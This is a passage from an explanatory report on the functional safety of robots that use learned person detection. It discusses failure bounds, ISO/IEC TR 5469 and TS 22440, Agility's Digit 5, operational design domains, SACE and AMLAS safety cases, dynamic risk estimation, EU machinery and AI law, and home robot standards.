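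The bound may also not measure the same thing as PFH_D. A broken relay counts as a dangerous failure even if nobody is near the robot, because it will still be broken when someone approaches. Thumm and colleagues count a failed prediction only if it leads to contact. Counting every failed prediction would give up to 11,700 dangerous failures an hour, which is too harsh for errors that may last a fraction of a second. But the designer has already taken exposure into account when determining whether the safety function needs PL d or PL e, so using rare exposure again to reach the required figure counts it twice.

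Thumm and colleagues call the bound necessary but not sufficient for PL d, because ISO 13849-1 has further requirements. For example, their system has a single channel, so it can't meet Category 3 on its own.

They also connected the system to a real arm, and in every trial the arm stopped before the operator could reach it. The failure bound doesn't apply to that test, which used a single depth camera instead of two ordinary ones. On a powerful PC, the median prediction took 66 milliseconds, although a new image arrived every 40. A hand at 2.0 m/s moves 13 centimetres in that time, and the group has yet to guarantee that no prediction takes much longer.

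### Which uses of AI the standards allow for

A manufacturer with a better measurement would still need an assessor to accept it as evidence. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report better known as TR 5469, gives assessors and manufacturers a way to sort cases. It contains guidance rather than requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

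The scheme grades AI by its role in the system.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible case at the bench |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | A learned model determines whether the arm stops for a person |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but without making its decisions | A learned model looks for signs that a camera is failing |
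| B1, B2 | Used only during development, with (B1) or without (B2) automatic decisions by the resulting function | A learned model generates test scenes for the engineers (B2) |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect influence on it | A learned scheduler keeps the arm away from the worker, so the scanner has to stop it less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and sufficiently separated from it | A learned controller steers the arm behind an independent safety layer |

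The ISO/IEC report also sorts AI technologies into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technologies using existing functional safety standards. For Class II, these standards aren't enough, but additional methods can make up for what they lack. For Class III, there were no known suitable methods when the report came out.

At level D, the class doesn't matter, because ordinary risk reduction applies to the separation. Level D is also the only level where the AI may keep learning during operation. At all other levels, Class II needs a suitable set of extra requirements, and Class III has no accepted route. The scheme thus supports keeping AI out of the safety function as the easy option but doesn't require it.

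The cameras at the bench are at level A1, so they are acceptable only if the model belongs in Class II. TR 5469 doesn't settle this for any particular model. It describes a procedure in which engineers define the properties they want in the data, the training and the output, find methods that establish those properties, and set criteria for accepting the result. The criteria it mentions include limits on estimated uncertainty, so a conformal bound could be one of them. The engineers would need another criterion for people the model doesn't detect at all.

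Different parts of one system can belong to different classes. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, engineers can review the software libraries that carry out a neural network's calculations as Class I, while the learned model is more likely to be in Class II or III. A manufacturer can therefore truthfully say that assessors have approved large parts of an AI system before anyone has approved the learned model.

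ISO and IEC are turning this guidance into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Its first part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, will contain the requirements and became an official project in May 2024. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, the requirements cover AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, and AI as a development tool. Manufacturers are supposed to use them together with existing functional safety standards, so ISO 13849-1 would still apply to a robot arm.

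BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as offering guidance. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* contains worked examples. When its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, it was a committee draft, a stage at which the text can still change.

NVIDIA vice-president Riccardo Mariani, whose company takes part in this work, told a Korean conference in early 2026 that the specification will set stricter or looser requirements depending on how complex the model is and how a system uses it. ZDNet Korea also reports his view that AI safety is a matter of quantifying and managing uncertainty rather than reducing errors. This view fits the approach of Thumm and colleagues well, although an error can still be too large even when it is well quantified.

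### Person detection for Digit

The American company Agility Robotics is trying to bring learned person detection into commercial use with Digit, a two-legged robot for warehouses and factories. Digit's earlier protection was conventional and did not have to recognise people. The third generation's only functional safety feature was a remote emergency stop, according to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*. In March 2025 the company announced a Category 1 stop, a programmable safety controller and an emergency stop on the robot itself.

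Punto Informatico's *Agility svela Digit 5* reports Agility's claim that Digit 4 was the first humanoid to pass an independent assessment against OSHA's industrial safety standards on a customer's production line. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Digit models before Digit 5 had to work behind barriers, so the assessment can hardly have covered learned person detection.

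Agility designed Digit 5, which it unveiled in September 2026, to work without a safety cage. Learned algorithms and several sensors detect people nearby, and the robot walks around them, stops or sits down. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* reports that a separate safety controller triggers the response when someone gets too close. If this controller relies on the learned detector, it can't respond to a person the detector has missed.

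In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive gives the example of a robot that meets her in an aisle. It has to recognise that she is a human, not a stone pillar, and then switch off parts of itself so that it can't endanger her. She calls this a hard problem and adds, "we have solved it". A robot that also stopped for pillars wouldn't need to tell the two apart, but it might be unable to get down the aisle.

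Her chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, was more cautious. He described the robot's computer as part of safety documentation that the company is still building, and would say only that the sensors are based on vision, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. He also said that the robot's response depends on what kind of human presence it detects. That makes the robot more useful, but it gives the detector more ways to be dangerously wrong than if it only had to choose between "person" and "no person".

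The computer is NVIDIA's IGX Thor. NVIDIA says Agility is building it into Agility's human detection system, together with software from the Halos package. The US accreditation body ANAB has accredited NVIDIA's inspection laboratory for such systems, and the laboratory helps partners prepare for certification by companies such as TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions, according to CyberGuy's *Humanoid robots just got a workplace safety system*. The accreditation confirms that the laboratory is competent and impartial, but it does not certify any detector, including Digit's.

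Buyers need to keep these claims apart, because each rests on different evidence.

| Object of the assessment | Typical evidence | Question that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | Failure rates and self-tests | Is the model's output right? |
| Safety controller | A complete specification and timed stops | Does the controller get a signal when a person is near? |
| Learned detector | Measured misses under stated conditions | Do the conditions at the buyer's site match? |

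The published accounts of Digit 5 mention no certificate for its learned detector and give no miss rate. Agility expects the robot to carry a CE mark, which it needs for sale in the European Union, and plans to give customers early access in the first half of 2027. The certificate for the MR-1 arm doesn't show that anyone has approved a learned detector either.

Agility is also adding protection from outside the robot. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that FORT Robotics will supply a hand-held device that lets a supervisor stop a robot, and systems that extend detection beyond Digit's own sensors. The device works independently of the learned detector, but relies on a supervisor watching the right robot at the right moment.

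Claims Journal reports that Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites. That is about 2% of the failure-free time needed to demonstrate even the least demanding end of PL d by testing alone. If every hour had been a successful test of person detection, the record would rule out failure rates above 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, a limit that falls within PL a. But the earlier robots worked behind barriers, so their hours provide almost no evidence of how often Digit 5 will fail to detect a person.

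## Safety arguments for stated conditions, and control of change after release

Nobody can completely specify learned perception, so some engineers argue only that the robot is safe under conditions for which they have evidence. They write down those conditions and keep checking that they still hold. At the bench, they would only have to show that the cameras recognise people with the lighting, work clothes and bins found there, rather than any person anywhere.

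The approach depends on the last premise of functional safety, that the machine and its surroundings stay as they were when the engineers assessed them. A heavier gripper was enough to break this premise for the arm with the scanner, and learned perception adds many more ways to break it.

### How an assessment goes out of date

Suppose the factory gives the arm a new task, handing finished parts to the worker. The engineers assessed the arm on the basis that it steers around hands, but a handover requires it to move towards one. Somebody has to program the new task, which gives an engineer a chance to reopen the hazard analysis. A home robot that takes spoken requests can get a new task several times a day without any engineer knowing.

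A software update can do harm even when it improves the software. If a new version locates hands more accurately but takes 0.05 seconds longer, the arm from the separation example needs another 13 centimetres of distance. The bench becomes more dangerous unless the team enters the new delay in the formula.

Retraining is harder to check than a change to ordinary software. Suppose the old model missed 100 of 10,000 recorded approaches, and the team retrains it with more pictures of crouching workers. The new model misses 80. It detects 70 of the approaches the old one missed, but also misses 50 that the old one detected. The overall miss rate has fallen, but workers who wear a particular glove may be more likely to be missed. With ordinary software, engineers can often work out which functions a change affects and retest those. Retraining can alter millions of the model's internal numbers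 at once, so they can't assume any part of its behaviour is unaffected.

As with the Sizewell B protection system, showing with 95% confidence that the retrained model meets even a modest target of no more than one missed approach in 1,000 takes about 3,000 new approaches without a miss. At four an hour, that is 750 hours, or about a month of running day and night. A factory that retrained monthly would replace each model just as its evidence was complete. Replaying stored recordings is much faster, but a team that keeps choosing whichever version does best on the same recordings will partly be choosing versions that did well by chance. Each release therefore needs some recordings that the developers haven't used before.

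The workplace can also change while the robot stays the same. The factory may buy grey jackets or replace the lamps. Workers may also change their habits, such as reaching in faster after seeing the arm avoid their hand many times.

### Conditions for the bench

An operational design domain is the set of conditions (place, people, light, objects and tasks) under which engineers claim a system is safe. The term comes from driverless cars. Fraunhofer IESE recommends dividing a machine's surroundings into six layers, a scheme taken from road vehicles, and the table applies this scheme to the bench.

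| Layer | Condition for the claim | Possible check during operation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed surfaces | The bins stand 0.8 to 1.1 metres above the floor | Switches under the bins |
| Installed equipment | The blind on the skylight is down | A contact on the blind |
| Temporary changes | No pallet or trolley blocks a camera's view | Comparison with a stored background |
| People and moving objects | At most two adults in works clothing, with hands no faster than 2.0 m/s | The learned model |
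| Light and air | 500 to 1,000 lux on the bench, no visible dust | A light meter, and a dust sensor |
| Digital information | The approved model is running, and its images are no more than 20 milliseconds old | A checksum and time stamps |

A full version would also list the tasks and the parts that the arm may handle.

Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) say in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, a method from the University of York, that it is hard to find the right level of detail for describing a system's operating domain. If the description for an office robot mentions only "walls", it overlooks translucent ones, which some sensors can't detect. "People" may be too broad for a shuttle bus, because children and adults pose different risks. But every added distinction multiplies the number of cases. Five kinds of glove, four lighting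 conditions, six postures and three bin heights give 360 combinations, and a second type of jacket doubles that.

Strict conditions also reduce output. If each of the six in the table held 98% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold at once 88.6% of the time. The arm would stand idle for about 55 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

### Noticing that the conditions no longer hold

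Suppose a third worker crouches behind the bin. The arm is now outside its domain, but only the learned model counts people, and it has missed this one, so the domain check fails for the same reason as the protection. A turnstile could provide an independent count, but it would put a sort of fence back around the bench.

Other conditions have no dedicated sensor, so engineers use a substitute. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that may drive itself only up to a certain intensity of rain. It has no instrument to detect that limit, but its windscreen wipers switch to their fast setting in somewhat lighter rain, so the car can err on the safe side by treating fast wiping as the boundary. A light meter beside the bench isn't a safe substitute, because it can give a normal reading while sunlight reflected off one shiny casting dazzles a camera.

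Boundaries can also be vague. Hawkins and colleagues describe a farm robot that is allowed to work in rain but not in snow. On a cold day the rain turns to sleet and then to snow, and the robot can't determine when it should have stopped.

Margins help when a condition can be measured. A drone that can safely fly in winds below 15 km/h might use a limit of 12 km/h. At the bench, the domain extends down to 500 lux, but the arm could stop when the light falls to 550 lux and restart only above 600. The gap between the stopping and restarting thresholds prevents the arm from stopping and starting whenever a small cloud passes.

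Fraunhofer IESE suggests a more general warning sign, called surprise. The system predicts what its sensors should detect next and compares this with what they actually detect. For example, something is wrong if a worker walks up to the bin and then vanishes from the images. A large and lasting mismatch should trigger a move to a safe state. This could catch conditions that nobody listed. But like a plausibility check, it gives no warning about a person the model has never detected, so Fraunhofer IESE overstates the case in writing that a system without surprises is working within its specification.

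A system that detects a problem needs a safe fallback. Hawkins and colleagues recommend defining a reduced operating domain, a smaller set of conditions for use after a fault. A shuttle bus that loses its long-range sensors could continue slowly on its short-range ones. The arm at the bench also has a good fallback if the factory has kept the laser scanner, since it can go back to stopping whenever anything crosses the old boundary. Handing control to a person is much less reliable. Hawkins and colleagues report that a driver can take around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over from an autonomous car, and at 100 km/h the car travels almost a kilometre in that time.

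### From a claim to its evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A small part of one for the bench might look like this.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The arm stops before it touches a hand at the bin |
| Argument | The cameras report the hand early enough for the arm to brake |
| Evidence | Recordings of workers' hands with known positions, and timed stops with the heaviest part |
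| Assumptions | No hand moves faster than 2.0 m/s, and the recordings represent the people who work there |

Writing down the assumptions lets later engineers check them when conditions change. For example, if the factory hires a worker who wears a prosthetic hand, the engineers can look up which evidence this affects.

SACE takes such a claim through eight stages. The team first defines the domain, the robot's autonomous capabilities and the scenarios it will meet, such as a worker reaching into the bin while the arm is picking. For each decision the arm could make, the team then looks for hazards by comparing the real situation with the one the controller has registered.

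| Hand in the arm's path | Controller registers | Arm continues | Arm stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | A hand | Collision through a bad decision | Safe |
| Yes | No hand | Collision through bad perception | Safe by luck |
| No | A hand | No contact, although the decision was bad | Lost production |
| No | No hand | Normal work | Lost production |

SACE describes the hazard without mentioning what the controller has registered: the arm is picking, a hand is in its path, and the arm continues at the same speed. This is useful because the same hazard then covers a hand missed because of glare or an unfamiliar glove, and a hand that is detected correctly but ignored by the planner.

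The team then writes a requirement for the whole arm, for example that it must have stopped before a hand can reach it, and only afterwards divides that requirement among the components. Suppose the arm moves at 0.25 m/s near the bin and brakes within 0.05 seconds and 1 centimetre, and the cameras need 0.1 seconds to report a hand's position to within 5 centimetres. A hand moving at 2.0 m/s covers 30 centimetres in those 0.15 seconds, and the arm covers 2.5 centimetres before it starts to brake. Adding the braking distance and the position error gives about 39 centimetres, so the cameras must detect every hand that comes within that distance of the arm. If the only available brake takes 0.1 seconds, the distance increases by 10 centimetres, and the team has to change either the cameras' requirement or the design.

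Under SACE, the team also checks at each level of the design what new failures that design could introduce. If glare can hide a hand, the team can add a different kind of sensor or narrow the domain. The argument must also cover the arm outside its domain, including how it detects the boundary and what it does there. Finally, the team verifies the arm through tests, simulation or mathematical proof.

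The weak point in this example is the word "every" in the camera requirement. SACE leaves the learned component to a companion method from York, Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). AMLAS adds requirements for the training data, the training and the tests of the finished model, and a further check once the model is running inside the larger system. For the bench, developers would have to explain in the AMLAS argument why the recordings contain enough crouching workers and why the measured miss rate is low enough.

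SACE covers only the work before release, and it assumes that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe". That definition is hard to agree on. Hawkins and colleagues recall that when the Law Commission consulted the British public on driverless cars, it offered three comparisons with human drivers as possible standards, and none won a majority.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products written mainly for driverless cars, also requires a safety case but doesn't prescribe a process for developing one. It lists many topics that the case must address, requires an independent assessment, and covers operation after release. The manufacturer must choose and monitor indicators that would show an assumption was wrong. For the bench, one indicator could be how often the scanner detects an object near the arm when the cameras have reported nobody.

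### The bias in arguing for safety

People who try to show that their robot is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this criticism of safety cases in 2011 and argued that analysts should instead try to show that a system is unsafe.

The Nimrod accident supports her argument. On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. They had left more than 40% of the hazards open.

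Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, having people who knew the aircraft write them, and renaming them "risk cases". SACE also provides some protection, because it includes a search for hazards and requires a separate argument for trusting the resulting list. Some teams also record reasons why a claim might be false and have to answer each one.

These are reasonable replies, but the criticism is stronger for learned perception than for older protective devices. The result of a light curtain's rod test does not depend on who performs it. With a learned detector, the manufacturer usually chooses the test images and can leave out difficult ones without meaning to. Having an outsider choose some of the images would be an easy precaution.

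### Estimating risk during operation

An operational design domain is either valid or not, but the risk within it changes from moment to moment. Fraunhofer IESE argue that worst-case assumptions reduce performance unnecessarily because the worst case is rare. They propose dynamic risk management, in which the machine estimates the current risk and adjusts its limits. One method, SINADRA, uses a Bayesian network to estimate the probability of a dangerous situation from several observations.

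Suppose there is a 5% chance that the worker will reach into the bin within the next second. Workers who are about to reach in are facing the tray instead of the bin only 10% of the time, while the others are facing the tray 70% of the time. If the cameras show the worker facing the tray, the probability becomes

(0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.7) ≈ 0.75%.

For a worker facing the bin, the same calculation gives about 14%. The arm could move faster in the first case and slow down in the second.

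Even if these estimates are right, they don't justify a speed at which the arm couldn't stop in time. A 0.75% chance each second adds up to 27 unexpected reaches in an hour of facing the tray, while PL d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

As with NVIDIA's external cameras, the risk estimator itself becomes a safety function if it can relax the protection, but not if it can only make it stricter. Fraunhofer IESE argues that the machine uses only changes that engineers have proven safe. This only partly resolves the problem, because a proven limit can still be wrong for the situation. The arm from the force-limiting example is allowed to hit a hand more than twice as fast as a chest, so if it mistook a chest for a hand, it would choose the limit proven for hands.

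Fraunhofer IESE's better argument concerns machines that can't simply stop, such as a rescue robot or a vehicle climbing a steep slope. No fixed response is safe for them, so something has to assess the situation.

Their white paper illustrates the method by estimating the risk to pedestrians near a machine, but it reports no measured effect on accidents or output. A related comparison comes from SARA shield, which uses geometry rather than a Bayesian network. The robot arm completed about ten percentage points more of its planned movement when the shield checked whether a hand could be trapped than when it always assumed one could. The gain came from using the positions of the body and the surfaces around it, which can be measured, and didn't require guessing what the person intended.

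### What European law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an overview by the French workplace-safety organisation EUROGIP. Six categories of product will need an assessment by an outside body before sale. The European Parliament's summary describes one of them as safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. Another covers machines with such systems built in.

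The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", as the testing company Intertek (2025) points out. The phrase suggests a model that keeps learning after delivery, and the model at the bench doesn't change between updates. But Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* argues that a model with fixed parameters may also count if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. This reading isn't official, and Intertek sells assessments. If it is right, the built-in camera system at the bench needs an outside assessor; otherwise the manufacturer may be able to assess it alone.

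The dispute matters less for a camera system sold separately as a device for detecting people. Such devices are on another list, and their manufacturers can do without an outside body only if they follow harmonised standards (those the EU has officially recognised) for all the relevant requirements. EUROGIP notes that no harmonised standards for AI are available yet under the Machinery Regulation.

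For machines with self-evolving behaviour or varying levels of autonomy, the regulation also prohibits the control system from making the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". This comes close to making an operational design domain compulsory. The machine must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. A separate log of safety software versions must cover five years after each upload. These records will help investigators find out which model was running and what it detected. They may be less useful if the model failed to detect a hand, unless the manufacturer also keeps the images.

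An update can change who is legally responsible for a machine. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) explains that the regulation now defines "substantial modification" and will require those who modify machinery to assess the risk. The definition includes digital changes that the manufacturer didn't plan, if they create a new hazard or increase a risk enough to require further protection. A factory that retrained the model with its own pictures could therefore take on the manufacturer's legal duties. The manufacturer can reduce this uncertainty by planning for retraining and specifying from the start what changes are allowed.

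Machines with AI in a safety function were also due to come under the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act. In July 2026, an EU law known as the AI omnibus moved machinery to a part of the Act where most of those rules don't apply directly. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

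*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an online guide to the omnibus, describes the protection as moved, not dropped. This fairly summarises the intention, but EUROGIP rightly adds that the effect depends on requirements the Commission has not yet written. Between January 2027 and August 2028, manufacturers may have to sell robots under the new regulation before its AI requirements apply. During that period, the general safety requirements will still apply, and manufacturers can use any recognised AI Act standards.

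### Can a home robot have a fixed domain?

ISO 13482 covers personal care robots and is now twelve years old. ISO is revising it, and the new version was moving into final approval in May 2026, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), an interview with Jae-Seong Lee. The revised standard matters more because ISO 25785-1, the planned standard for balancing robots, does not cover homes.

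Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, argues that a home robot can't be confined to a fixed set of conditions. In his view, one that is safe only in standard rooms with healthy adults isn't really a home robot. Homes contain children, visitors, pets, clutter and people whose behaviour varies from day to day, and he considers these baseline conditions rather than edge cases.

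More fundamentally, he argues that robot and person change each other's behaviour, so safety depends on both. Suppose an elderly resident stumbles and grabs the robot's arm for support. The arm at the bench would yield to the contact, which is right for a factory worker but could make the resident fall. After a few weeks the resident may also walk less carefully because the robot is usually there to hold on to.

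Lee says the revision covers hazard identification and risk assessment but sets no binding criteria or test methods for such effects. He also asks whose way of walking should count as normal, given that older people, the main intended users, are not systematically represented in the groups writing the standard. This is a fair question about any limit based on assumed behaviour, including the 1.6 m/s walking speed used in factories.

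His argument is convincing against a domain defined by tidy rooms and healthy adults, but weaker against one defined by what the robot may do. Robot vacuum cleaners are low, light and slow, so they can work around children, pets and clutter without their makers knowing much about the household. A larger robot could likewise be allowed to fetch the post and pick up laundry, but not to carry hot liquids, lift people or use the stairs.

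Such a robot would do much less than buyers expect of a humanoid, and each further task would need its own assessment. Manufacturers may also struggle to reconcile a general-purpose home robot with the Machinery Regulation, because it is hard to tell which actions go beyond a robot's defined task when that task is "any household task".
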